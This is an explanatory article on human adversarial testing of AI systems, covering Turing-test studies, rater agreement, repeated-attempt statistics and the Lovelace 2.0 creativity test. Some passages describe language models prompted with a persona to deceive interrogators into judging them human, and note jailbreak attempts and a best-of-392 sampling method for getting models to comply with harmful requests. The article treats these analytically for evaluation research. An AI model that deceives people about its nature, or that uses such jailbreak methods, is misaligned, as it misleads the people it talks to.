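# Human adversarial testers in AI evaluation: verdicts, criticism and repeated attempts

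## What a human adversarial tester does and how a verdict can go wrong

A human adversarial tester chooses what to ask an artificial intelligence (AI) system and tries to expose its failures. The system may be a chatbot, a program that writes proofs or a medical assistant, and the tester may be a specialist or a member of the public. Somebody then records a verdict on whether the system succeeded or failed. The best-known example is the interrogator in a Turing test, who questions a machine and a person by text and has to say which is which.

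Most AI evaluation uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. A computer can run one overnight. A human tester is slower, costs more, and may reach a verdict that another tester would not.

### Three jobs, often one person

The tester chooses tasks, looks for weaknesses by criticising the system's answers and asking again, and gives the verdict. In an informal test, one person does all of this in a single sitting, but the jobs require different abilities, and which of them is hard depends on the task. *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* (Hernández-Orallo, 2020) separates the effort of producing a task from the effort of solving it and the effort of verifying the solution. A challenging maze for a robot takes work to design, but anyone can see whether the robot got out. Picking a poem for translation takes a minute, but only someone who reads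 both languages well can judge the result. For tasks like the poem, Hernández-Orallo warns that human judges bring subjectivity, bias and unreliability, and that the method does not scale. He proposes training machines as judges, but a person still has to establish that the machines' verdicts are right.

A tester who also gives the verdict may be biased, because someone who has spent an hour trying to break a system has a stake in having broken it. Dividing the work can reduce this bias. In a protocol proposed in the online discussion *Does the adversarial Turing test exist?*, three to five people under a confidentiality agreement write the questions, a committee without AI company employees reviews them, and at least 30 other people, who need no AI expertise, judge the answers. Running it once would take more than 30 people. Another drawback of dividing the work is that a judge who works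 from a transcript cannot ask about anything it leaves unclear.

The designer also has to decide who should test the system. *Reality Check* (2025) assigns experts to vulnerabilities that take skill to find, and members of the public to failures that experts would not think of, such as those that appear in another language or culture. It also lists automated generation of test questions as an option.

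### What a tester adds to a fixed set of questions

Andrew Ng (2026) points out in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* that teams can read a published benchmark and so end up tuning their models to it, at least indirectly. When a judge may ask anything, he notes, teams have no set list of questions to prepare for. Hernández-Orallo describes the resulting cycle, in which researchers publish a benchmark, systems soon match human scores on it (sometimes through statistical shortcuts in the data), and a harder benchmark replaces it.

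A tester can also follow up on an answer. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked seven language models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it then had to use it. The models failed 40% of the tasks that asked for a new example and 40% of those that asked for a change to an existing one. With people, an examiner can often stop at the definition, because someone who can define a haiku can usually recognise one, but that inference failed for these models. Newer models have since superseded all seven, so the percentages are dated. The study also exposed this gap with a fixed set of questions. Once somebody knows about a weakness, they can write it into a benchmark, so the tester's advantage is in finding weaknesses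 that nobody has written down yet.

*DepthCharge* (Sheppert, 2026) uses a program to pick out concepts from a model's answer and ask increasingly specialised follow-up questions about them. Across five models and four subjects, the measured depth a model reached before its answers failed ranged from 3.45 to 7.55 levels, and the ranking of the models changed with the subject. Sheppert acknowledges that the scores depend on which model marks the answers. Because software asked the questions, the study is stronger evidence for using follow-up questions in general than for having humans ask them.

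Benchmarks are still worth keeping, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends pairing adversarial testing with conventional testing. A tester who wants only failures can always get them by asking for the impossible, so Hernández-Orallo tells testers to look for the most informative tasks, which are those the system has about an even chance of getting right. This is good advice for measuring ability, but it suits safety testing less well because the failure that matters may be rare.

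### One test, from request to stopping rule

Suppose a tester wants to know how well a chatbot plans for a household. She asks for five dinners for four people, costing under £60, with no gluten because one of the children has coeliac disease.

At this first step, the test's designer chooses where tasks come from. A tester who invents them on the day may think of something no one anticipated, but using an approved list lets another tester repeat the exercise. A referee, a second person with a veto, can reject an unfair task, such as the same dinners for £6.

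The chatbot answers with a tidy plan that costs £54, but Wednesday's stir-fry contains ordinary soy sauce, which is made with wheat. Even a test like this requires deciding beforehand which version of the chatbot to use, whether it may search the web, and whether its first answer is the one that counts.

She then criticises the answer, saying either that the soy sauce contains wheat or only that one of the dinners is unsafe. The first criticism tests whether the chatbot can carry out a correction, while the second tests whether it can find its own mistake. Testers who differ on this are running different tests, so the designer has to specify how much a criticism may reveal.

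In the refinement round the chatbot substitutes a gluten-free sauce, and the bill rises to £63. It has failed if only one round is allowed, though it would quite possibly pass with a second. The choice of how many rounds to allow can therefore decide the verdict by itself.

A rubric that requires four portions, no gluten and a cost under £60 makes it easier to reach a verdict on a meal plan. It doesn't settle whether a plan that is right only on the third answer counts as a success. A parent who reads the plan once and goes shopping needs the first answer to be right, while a patient user can wait for the third. The designer chooses one of these standards or records the result under both, and decides whether the tester or someone else applies the rubric.

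The tester then switches domains and asks for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. A comment on the post *General intelligence test* explains that the new domain is kept secret because only a system with general ability could be confident in advance of handling whatever the tester picks. The designer must specify who picks the domain and whether failing in one domain means failing the whole test.

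The last item is the stopping rule, which here might be two refinement rounds per task and three domains. Without such a rule, a tester who expects failure can continue until the chatbot fails, while one who admires it can stop after the first good session, and both could truthfully report what they saw.

### Reliability, reproducibility and validity

Reliability is how far a verdict would stay the same with another tester, task or occasion. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026) puts it as the consistency of observed scores over replications of a measurement procedure. AERA's *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), a chapter of the standards for educational and psychological testing, counts differences between qualified raters as error, and also the differences that arise because a test used these tasks and not others from the same domain. Two raters may agree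 entirely about the dinner plan and still know little about how the chatbot would do for another family. (Generalisability theory, a statistical method from educational testing, divides the error among such sources.)

A result is reproducible if another team can obtain it by following the published procedure. An attempt to reproduce it can fail simply because the developer has withdrawn the model or the report omits the instructions that the testers received. Even when raters who trained together agree closely, a second team working only from the paper may get a different result.

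In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score supports claims about the thing it is meant to measure. *SPHERE* (2025) notes that a measure can be reliable without being valid. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give the absurd example of defining an unsafe answer as one that contains the word "hibiscus". All raters would agree and any team could reproduce the count, but it would have nothing to do with safety.

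Wrong verdicts are harder to spot in real cases. Hernández-Orallo observes that when a machine fools a judge, the machine may be good, the judge may be bad, or both. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022) reports on Turing-like tests with 1,126 human judges and 25,650 trials, in which the outcome depended on the task, the wording of the question and the characteristics of the judge, among other things. Benchmarks have similar problems. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 of them and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

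### Measuring agreement between raters

The simplest check on reliability is to have two people rate the same conversations independently. Take an invented case with 100 conversations.

| | Rater B: success | Rater B: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: success | 10 | 10 |
| Rater A: failure | 10 | 70 |

The raters agree on 80 conversations, so observed agreement is 0.80. But most conversations are failures in both raters' eyes, and two people who mostly say "failure" will often coincide by luck. Each rater says "success" 20% of the time. If they did so at random, both would say "success" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and both "failure" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which makes chance agreement 0.68. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieve:

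κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Although the two raters' raw agreement rate is 0.80, they agree on only 10 of the 30 conversations that at least one of them calls a success. Each rater has an overall success rate of 20%, so a report that gave only those rates would not show the disagreement.

Kappa also depends on how common successes are. If the raters had agreed on 40 successes and 40 failures and disagreed on the other 20, with each rater calling 10 of those successes, observed agreement would still be 0.80, but chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.60. Other coefficients define chance differently, so a coefficient is hard to interpret unless it is named. Bean and colleagues, who had 46 papers reviewed twice, report a mean of 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger version, which treats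 every category as equally likely by chance. That version gives 0.60 on the invented table.

And raters who agree can be wrong together. Chouldechova and colleagues show what a judge's errors do to a success rate. Let α be the true rate. The measured rate is, on average,

(share of real successes recognised) × α + (share of real failures passed by mistake) × (1 − α)

In one example, two systems both have a true success rate of 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46. On the first system, the judge recognises 90% of successes and wrongly passes 30% of failures. On the second, the judge recognises 76% of successes and wrongly passes 16% of failures. The comparison is unfair despite equal overall accuracy, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

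### What repetition does to a result

AI systems often give different answers to the same request, so a tester who asks again may see something new. Let p be the probability of some event in one attempt. The probability that it does not happen is 1 − p, and over k independent attempts the probability that it never happens is (1 − p)^k. The probability of seeing it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

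Suppose a chatbot makes a dangerous mistake with probability 0.05 per attempt. In 20 attempts with the same unchanged chatbot, the mistake appears at least once with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Repeated attempts can also make a system look better without any change to it. A weak system that passes by luck with probability 0.1 per session has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five sessions.

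The formula holds only if attempts are independent and p stays fixed. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) cautions that it may not describe attempts that adapt to earlier ones, or requests of unequal difficulty. Human testers often adapt, and someone who learns from each failed attempt will tend to find a weakness sooner than the formula predicts, while someone stuck on one idea may never find it. A refinement round is also not an independent attempt, since the system has seen the criticism. Unequal difficulty can make the formula's estimate much too high. If half the tasks never trigger the mistake and the other half trigger it with probability 0.1 per attempt, the average is still 0.05, but after 20 attempts per task the mistake has appeared on about 44% of tasks, not the 64% the formula gives.

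Published comparisons have gone wrong by giving one method more attempts than another. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31 for two ways of getting a model to comply with harmful requests. For the method that scored 0.89, the researchers had selected the most promising of 392 responses to each request, but they had used only one response per request for the other method. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 0.98 probability of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. The two rates therefore measure different things, and the gap between them can't show which method works better. Chouldechova and colleagues also found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously, so readers may be unable to detect the problem.

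The extra attempts helped the attacker there, but on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, they helped developers. The leaderboard's policy let a few favoured companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models. (Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, a competing developer, and the study began when they asked the organisers why the leaderboard seemed to show Cohere's model less often than proprietary ones.) The best of many noisy scores tends to be too high even if all the variants are equally good, which is why Singh and colleagues want every submitted result published permanently.

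The number of attempts matters less when the goal is to show that a failure can happen. One documented failure proves that, however long the tester took to find it, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of adversarial testing from their criticism. But one failure doesn't show how often it happens. Any claim about frequency, or about one system beating another, needs the number of attempts per task, the number of sessions and the rule for combining them. A claim that the tester found nothing needs the same information, because a mistake with probability 0.05 per attempt has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 independent attempts, and it takes 59 attempts to bring that chance below 5%.

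## Turing tests with human interrogators

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's typed questions. The man pretends to be the woman, the woman tries to help the interrogator, and the interrogator has to say which is which. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before.

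Turing's test compares two error rates and needs no pass mark. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that the best-known number in Turing's paper belongs to a separate prediction. Turing expected that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. Organisers of later contests turned this into a rule that a machine passes if it fools 30% of its judges.

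Turing fixed very little else about the interrogator. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that he set neither the length of the game nor the number of games, and never said that there had to be a time limit. He illustrated the kind of questioning he had in mind by comparing the game without the second player to a viva voce, an oral examination that tests whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the candidate's sonnet opens with a comparison to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether a spring day would do as well, and the candidate replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner says that a winter's day would scan, and the candidate answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. The second question depends on the first answer, and the examiner needs to know some poetry to think of it, but Turing gives no rule for finding such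 an examiner.

In a BBC radio discussion in January 1952, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said to Think?*, Turing described a test in which a jury questions a machine, which passes if it fools a considerable proportion of the jurors. He said the jurors should not be experts on machines. Each jury should sit many times and sometimes question a real man, so that jurors could not answer "machine" every time without thinking. The man is an early version of a human control, a person who takes the same test under the same conditions. Turing thought it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood a chance against a jury free to ask anything.

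### Judges at the Loebner Prize

The Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots, ran from 1991 to 2019. In the first contest, each program and each person kept to a single topic. Stuart Shieber (1994) reports in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* that five of the ten judges mistook a program for a person. Three judges mistook a woman who answered questions about Shakespeare for a machine, one of them because no human would know so much about him. A BBVA OpenMind article gives transcripts from later five-minute tests in which interrogators made the same two mistakes.

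Judges were harder to fool when they could compare a machine directly with a person. *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game* (Shah and Warwick, 2010) reports that no machine reached the 30% mark in paired tests at the 2008 contest. In 2014 the organisers of a different event announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. The blog post *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) objects that the judges identified the program correctly almost 70% of the time, when a pass requires them to do no better than chance. The judges also had to hold two conversations at once in their five minutes, and some replies came after long delays.

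### A three-party test of language models

Large language models (LLMs), which learn to write from very large collections of text, are much better at conversation than these chatbots. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, tested several LLMs with 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. The paper circulated as a preprint in 2025 and appeared in the journal PNAS in May 2026.

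Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as a witness, the paper's word for someone the interrogator questions. On a split screen, the interrogator exchanged messages with a human witness and a machine witness, both trying to seem human. After at most five minutes, the interrogator chose the one they believed to be human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

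Having a person in every game makes the results much easier to interpret. An earlier study, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), tested GPT-4 in two-party games, where the interrogator talked to one witness at a time. The best version of GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games, close to a coin toss, while real people passed in only 66%. An interrogator in a two-party game can also pass any machine by calling every witness human, which isn't possible when they have to choose which of two witnesses is the human.

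The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. All the language models had instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also had the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona in an exploratory study, after trying five prompts on seven models, and then tested it in new games. The new games matter because picking the best of many attempts can inflate a score, as it did on Chatbot Arena.

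A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator chose it over the person.

| Machine witness | Students | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% of 107 games | 76% of 147 |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% of 108 | 65% of 139 |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% of 53 | 47% of 70 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% of 65 | 42% of 76 |
| ELIZA | 18% of 60 | 27% of 73 |
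| GPT-4o without persona | 17% of 54 | 25% of 71 |

The persona, in which people told GPT-4.5 how to appear humanlike, roughly doubled its win rate. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. In the UC San Diego press release *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that takes.

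The choice of interrogators also mattered. Every machine did worse against the students than against the Prolific workers, and for LLaMa with the persona the gap was 19 percentage points, too large to be explained by chance at these sample sizes. Jones and Bergen would have reported that LLaMa won slightly less than half its games if they had tested only students, and that it beat real people if they had tested only Prolific workers.

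### What the interrogators asked

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of the games. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19%, and in 13% they checked whether it knew about its surroundings, such as the weather or the layout of the game. They asked questions about knowledge and reasoning, the kind Turing used in his examples, in only 12%.

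Interrogators were most often right in games where they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions. Asking about the weather or human experiences worked worst. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily answer questions about experiences like being in love because their training text contains so much about them. But interrogators chose their own strategies, and those who thought of trying a jailbreak may have been better at the game anyway.

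The students' advantage supports that caution. They asked more logic and maths questions than the Prolific workers, who asked more about emotions and taboo subjects. But the students were more accurate with all but one of the strategies, so their choice of questions can't explain much of the gap. They may have done better because student interrogators and student witnesses knew the same slang and the same places to eat on campus, so the interrogators could check whether a witness knew them.

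Interrogators most often explained their verdicts by citing the witness's writing style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%), and many reported only a gut feeling. The most accurate verdicts relied on how directly a witness dealt with questions, or on gaps in its knowledge. One interrogator judged a witness human because it lacked knowledge "that any AI should know". The judge who mistook the Shakespeare enthusiast for a machine in 1991 had reasoned similarly. That inference is often right now, but it was wrong in 1991, when programs knew very little. Jones and Bergen accordingly say that the test measures humanlikeness, and intelligence only indirectly. Finding out whether a machine can do a job requires a different test, such as the Turing-AGI Test that Ng proposes.

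### Why a pass is hard to prove

A machine passes when interrogators can't reliably pick out the person. To demonstrate this, researchers have to show that a difference is absent, but a badly run experiment could miss a difference that exists. If all the interrogators had chosen at random, every machine in the table, including ELIZA, would have won about half its games.

The experiment included ELIZA to check whether interrogators were simply guessing. ELIZA won 11 of 60 games against the students and 20 of 73 against the Prolific workers, far below the half that guessing would produce. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, see the same figures as a bad sign, because almost a quarter of verdicts favoured a program about 60 years old. Jones and Bergen examined the games ELIZA won and found that many interrogators had chosen it because it didn't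 behave as they expected an AI to. One doubted that an AI would be so rude. These reasons show that the interrogators were paying attention, but they also cast doubt on the interrogators' judgement. ELIZA is also such a weak opponent that spotting it shows only that the experiment could detect a large difference.

Small samples are a separate problem, because if a machine passes whenever its win rate isn't significantly below half, a researcher can make a pass more likely by running fewer games. GPT-4.5 without the persona won 32 of its 76 games against Prolific workers, or 42%, which is not significantly below half (p = 0.09). At the same win rate, about 110 games would have made the difference significant.

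LLaMa's result with the students has the same weakness. Its 49 wins in 108 games give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 55%, so the students may have done no better than chance, or they may have been right more than 60% of the time. A stricter rule would set a margin in advance, for instance by requiring the whole interval to lie above 40%. LLaMa with the persona would then pass against the Prolific workers but fail against the students.

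Wellyanto and colleagues ran into this difficulty with a harder version of the game, in which the machine imitates a particular person and the interrogator is that person's friend or colleague. The interrogators picked the real person over the machine in 13 of 20 rounds. They needed 15 for a significant result at the usual 5% level, so the experiment can't show whether they could tell the difference. The researchers call their rates suggestive and don't claim that the machine passed. They also restored the human impersonator, which most modern tests leave out, as a comparison for the machine. When the machine competed against the person's friends at the imitation, interrogators chose the machine in 7 of 10 rounds, again too few to be conclusive.

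GPT-4.5 with the persona had a win rate significantly above half in both groups, so the verdict on it doesn't depend on a null result. Rahimov and colleagues object that even a perfect imitation of a person would win only half the time, so a higher rate means that something was wrong with the experiment. Jones and Bergen reply that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of a person, and some real people fit that idea badly. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

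The reply explains the number but answers only part of the objection. An interrogator who finds no difference between the witnesses will be right half the time. The Prolific workers chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 76% of games, so they were evidently responding to some difference and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. An interrogator who did the same and then reversed every verdict would have been right 76% of the time, but participants received no feedback between rounds and so could not discover this. The experiment shows that untrained people could not identify the person, not that the machine's messages were indistinguishable from a person's. Jones and Bergen concede that in one sense a significant difference in either direction might count as failing.

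### Longer games and better interrogators

Temtsin and colleagues (2025) argue that the studies claiming a machine passed did not follow Turing's instructions, and that short games with unskilled judges are too easy. Their own experiment used the three-party game with no time limit and tested GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model older than GPT-4.5. Rahimov and colleagues report that interrogators correctly identified the machine in 97% of cases, and attribute this to the longer conversations.

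The choice of model could account for much of this. Jones and Bergen's interrogators identified GPT-4o without a persona as a machine in 79% of games, and they had no more than five minutes. Measuring the effect of extra time would require giving similar interrogators longer with the same model.

Jones and Bergen extended the games from five minutes to 15 in a second experiment, with 205 Prolific workers and 396 games. Interrogators had to use the full 15 minutes, and the median conversation with each witness rose to 22 messages. LLaMa, with the same persona as before, won 56% of its games, and ELIZA fell to 17%. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers substituted GPT-5, which won 59%. With the extra time, interrogators got somewhat better at catching ELIZA but still did no better than chance against the language models. This is good evidence against the claim that they had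 failed earlier because five minutes was too short. An hour might still make a difference, and Jones and Bergen recommend trying it.

They did not test the part of the objection that concerns skill. Rahimov and colleagues want experienced evaluators, longer conversations and a reason for everyone to try hard. In their experiment, an off-the-shelf language model passed a simple test but failed an enhanced one. In the simple test, a participant chatted for two minutes with a single partner, always an AI, for a fixed payment of $0.50. In the enhanced test, a participant passed a short quiz on the instructions and then had five minutes with a person and an AI side by side. The person was on the interrogator's side, and each of them earned another $0.50 if the interrogator was right.

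This shows that the conditions of a test can change the verdict on the same model. It can't show which condition did it, because the enhanced test changed the time, the comparison, the payment and the role of the human witness all at once. Nor does it say anything about skill, since the participants came from Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. (Giving the humans a shared goal is a promising idea in its own right. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), in *ToM4AI 2025*, include a paper on a game without a fixed interrogator, in which two people win only if both identify the machine.)

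Evidence is mixed on whether some people are better at detecting AI. In the 2023 study, Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models detected the AI more often, as did people who had played more games. In the 2026 paper, nothing they measured consistently predicted accuracy, including age, knowledge of language models and frequency of chatbot use. This is their main reply to the call for better judges, but it is limited because participants rated their own knowledge, and someone can know a good deal about how language models work without being good at questioning them. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology and letting interrogators practise with feedback.

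Researchers who want skilled interrogators have to select them before the test. Suppose that all 284 participants in the five-minute games had been guessing. Each played four games as interrogator, and a guesser gets all four right one time in 16, so about 18 of them would have had perfect records. A researcher who picked those 18 afterwards would appear to have found a group that no machine could fool. Researchers can avoid this by holding qualifying games, choosing interrogators based on the results, and then counting only new games against a machine those interrogators haven't met.

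The choice of interrogators also changes what a pass means. Turing asked in 1952 for jurors who were not experts on machines. A test with such jurors shows whether a machine can fool ordinary people, which is what a bank worried about fraud wants to know. But researchers who want to claim that a machine's conversation can't be told from a person's need the best interrogators they can find, because one person who can reliably tell the difference is enough to refute that claim.

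### Judges who cannot ask questions

To see how much questioning contributes, Rathi, Bergen and Jones, in *Judging the Judges*, had people and language models judge transcripts of Turing tests that others had conducted. Both groups were less accurate than the original interrogators, so being able to choose the next question seems to help even untrained people.

AI judges did much better in an expanded version of *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, which covers 72,191 Turing-like tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. The researchers had first collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks. Three were language tasks (captioning an image, associating words and holding a conversation) and three were vision tasks (naming the dominant colour in a scene, listing three objects in it, and looking at it while equipment recorded eye movements). The judges only had to say whether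 a response came from a person or a machine, not whether it was correct, according to a summary by Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute.

The AI systems often deceived the human judges, but even simple AI judges were better than people at telling AI responses from human ones. A program can pick up patterns across thousands of responses that someone looking at a single caption would never notice, so responses that people find indistinguishable may still differ in ways software can detect. This doesn't show that AI judges could replace interrogators in a live game, where the judge also has to think of a question that will expose the machine. The language models that read Rathi and colleagues' transcripts did poorly even though they didn't have to come up with questions.

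### The Kurzweil–Kapor wager and Metaculus

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. Under their rules, published as *A Wager on the Turing Test*, three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours per candidate. The interviews take 24 hours in total and yield verdicts from three judges, whereas Jones and Bergen's five-minute games took roughly 70 hours in total and produced 1,023 verdicts.

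To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three human candidates. A failed session doesn't settle the bet, because Kurzweil wins if any computer passes before the deadline.

Two hours is long enough for a proper viva, with follow-up questions on several subjects. The weakness is the number of judges. Suppose that each judge has a 0.3 probability of mistaking the computer for a person, the error rate in Turing's prediction, and that the judges err independently. The probability that at least two of them do so is

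3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.189 + 0.027 = 0.216

If the judges err independently, a computer that each of them would catch 70% of the time still meets the first criterion in about 22% of sessions. The figure will be different if their errors are correlated, perhaps because one of the three people is unusually stiff and makes every judge suspicious, and three verdicts are too few to detect such a correlation.

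The first criterion is also easy to meet if the judges are only guessing. A judge who guesses which of the four candidates is the computer will be wrong three times in four, and a panel of three such judges would pass the computer 84% of the time. The second criterion, the ranking, makes the test harder because the computer must rank level with or above most of the people. Even so, a computer ranked at random would meet it more often than not, because ties count in its favour. The rules do not include a weak machine such as ELIZA to test whether the judges can detect a computer at all.

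The forecasting website Metaculus uses a similar test in a question about when the first general AI system will arrive. Its definition of an "adversarial" Turing test requires that judges be instructed to ask "interesting and difficult questions, designed to advantage human participants", and to try to unmask the computer. This addresses a shortcoming of Jones and Bergen's experiment, in which most interrogators made small talk. But the definition doesn't specify the number of judges, and a single demonstrated pass is sufficient. If developers used three-judge panels with the error rate above and required only a majority, a computer would have a 52% chance of passing at least once in three independent sessions and a 70% chance in five. A forecaster who hears about a successful demonstration would need to know how many failed sessions came before it.

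## The Lovelace 2.0 test: an examiner who keeps adding requirements

A machine in a Turing test can do better by dodging questions. MIT Technology Review's *Rewriting the Rules of Turing's Imitation Game* (2015) quotes an exchange in which someone asks Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a Ukrainian boy, how many legs a camel has. It answers "Something between 2 and 4" and changes the subject. Dodging is much harder when the examiner asks for a piece of work, such as a story or a drawing, and lists what it must contain. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, proposed such a test in 2014 and called it Lovelace 2.0, after an earlier test that he thought no machine could pass.

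### The 2001 Lovelace Test

In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci complained that the Turing test rewards programmers for tricking judges. They named their alternative after Ada Lovelace, the 19th-century mathematician who wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had no pretensions to originate anything. A machine passes their test if it produces something by a process it can repeat, rather than by a hardware fluke, and its designer cannot explain how. Someone with the designer's knowledge and resources may stand in for the designer. The survey *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) gives a fuller wording, in which the explanation must appeal to the machine's architecture, knowledge base and core functions.

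Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, repeats the criticism that the original Lovelace Test is unbeatable, because anyone with the resources to build the machine could also explain its output, given enough time. He thinks this holds even for a machine that learns, because the designer can deduce what data it would have needed. He was a little more cautious in an interview for Slate's *How Creative Is Your Computer?*, where he said it was very unlikely that a programmer would fail to work out the explanation.

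Whether he is right depends on what counts as an explanation. A large language model's developers can describe how it learns from text and chooses each word, but they usually can't trace why it wrote a particular line. If the general description is enough, no machine can pass. If the designer has to trace the line, a machine might pass merely because nobody understands it well, which would be poor evidence of creativity.

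### Riedl's four conditions

Riedl's test doesn't depend on what the designer can explain. A human evaluator chooses a type of artefact, t, and a set of constraints, C. The AI system passes if and only if:

1. it creates an artefact of type t;
2. the artefact conforms to C, where each constraint can be anything expressible in natural language;
3. the evaluator is satisfied that the artefact is a valid example of t and meets C;
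4. a human referee determines that the combination of t and C is not impossible.

In Riedl's example, the evaluator asks for a story in which a boy falls for a girl, aliens kidnap him, and she saves the world, helped by a cat that can talk. He argues that such constraints make the test "Google-proof", since a machine is unlikely to find such a story ready-made. He also claims that they help against the Chinese Room, the philosopher John Searle's argument that a program could manipulate symbols by following rules without understanding the symbols. That claim is weaker, because Searle's argument applies to any program, however good its stories are.

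The artefact doesn't have to be beautiful. Riedl told Slate that an average person can play Pictionary but can't produce a Picasso, and that he did not want to confuse intelligence with skill. He thinks some kinds of artefact require more intelligence than others. Writing a story takes common sense, planning and an understanding of what other people think and feel, so he treats a test that asks for stories as a test of intelligence as well as creativity.

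The referee protects the system from an evaluator who demands something that no person could do. Riedl wants the referee to be an expert on t, the type of artifact requested, and to be able to veto a request. The strength of this protection depends on the wording of the fourth condition. Riedl's paper rules out requests that are "impossible", but *Creativity and Machine Learning* quotes a version that rules out requests that are unrealistic for an average human. A short story that never uses the letter e is possible (Georges Perec wrote a whole novel that way), but few people could write one in an afternoon. A referee would have to allow that request under the first wording but could veto it under the second. The second wording fits Riedl's aims better, since he asks only that machines create at an amateur level. Under either wording, the referee can veto only the request and cannot overrule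 an evaluator who unreasonably rejects a good story.

### Calculating a score

Passing a single test proves little, because the request may have been easy. Riedl therefore has each evaluator run a series. The first test has one constraint, the second has two, and so on, and the evaluator stops at the first failure. Let H be the set of evaluators, |H| the number of them, and nᵢ the number of the first test that the system fails with evaluator i. Riedl's formula for the system's creativity is

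Σ nᵢ / |H|

Suppose that three evaluators test the same system.

| Evaluator | Type of artefact | First failed test (nᵢ) | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Short story | 4 | 3 |
| Ben | Limerick | 3 | 2 |
| Chloe | Drawing | 8 | 7 |

The formula gives (4 + 3 + 8) / 3 = 5. But Riedl describes the result as the mean number of tests passed, which is (3 + 2 + 7) / 3 = 4. The two always differ by one, because an evaluator whose first failure comes at test 4 has seen three passes. To match the description, the formula should be

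Σ (nᵢ − 1) / |H|

Riedl evidently meant the lower figure, since he told MIT Technology Review that "The number of rounds passed produces a score." *Creativity and Machine Learning* repeats the formula and the description without noting that they disagree. The slip doesn't affect rankings that use the same formula for every system. But it gives a system that fails every evaluator's first request a score of 1 instead of 0, and it could mislead someone comparing scores from two studies that used different versions.

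### Unequal constraints and unlucky failures

The procedure counts every constraint as one unit of difficulty, even though requiring a cat in a story is much easier than requiring that each sentence begin with the next letter of the alphabet. Evaluators may also count constraints differently. Riedl's alien story has three if each event is a constraint, but five if the cat's help and its ability to talk count separately. In the table, the score doesn't show whether Chloe's drawings reached test 8 because the system draws well or because she asked for easy things. Without her result, the average number of tests passed would fall from 4 to 2.5.

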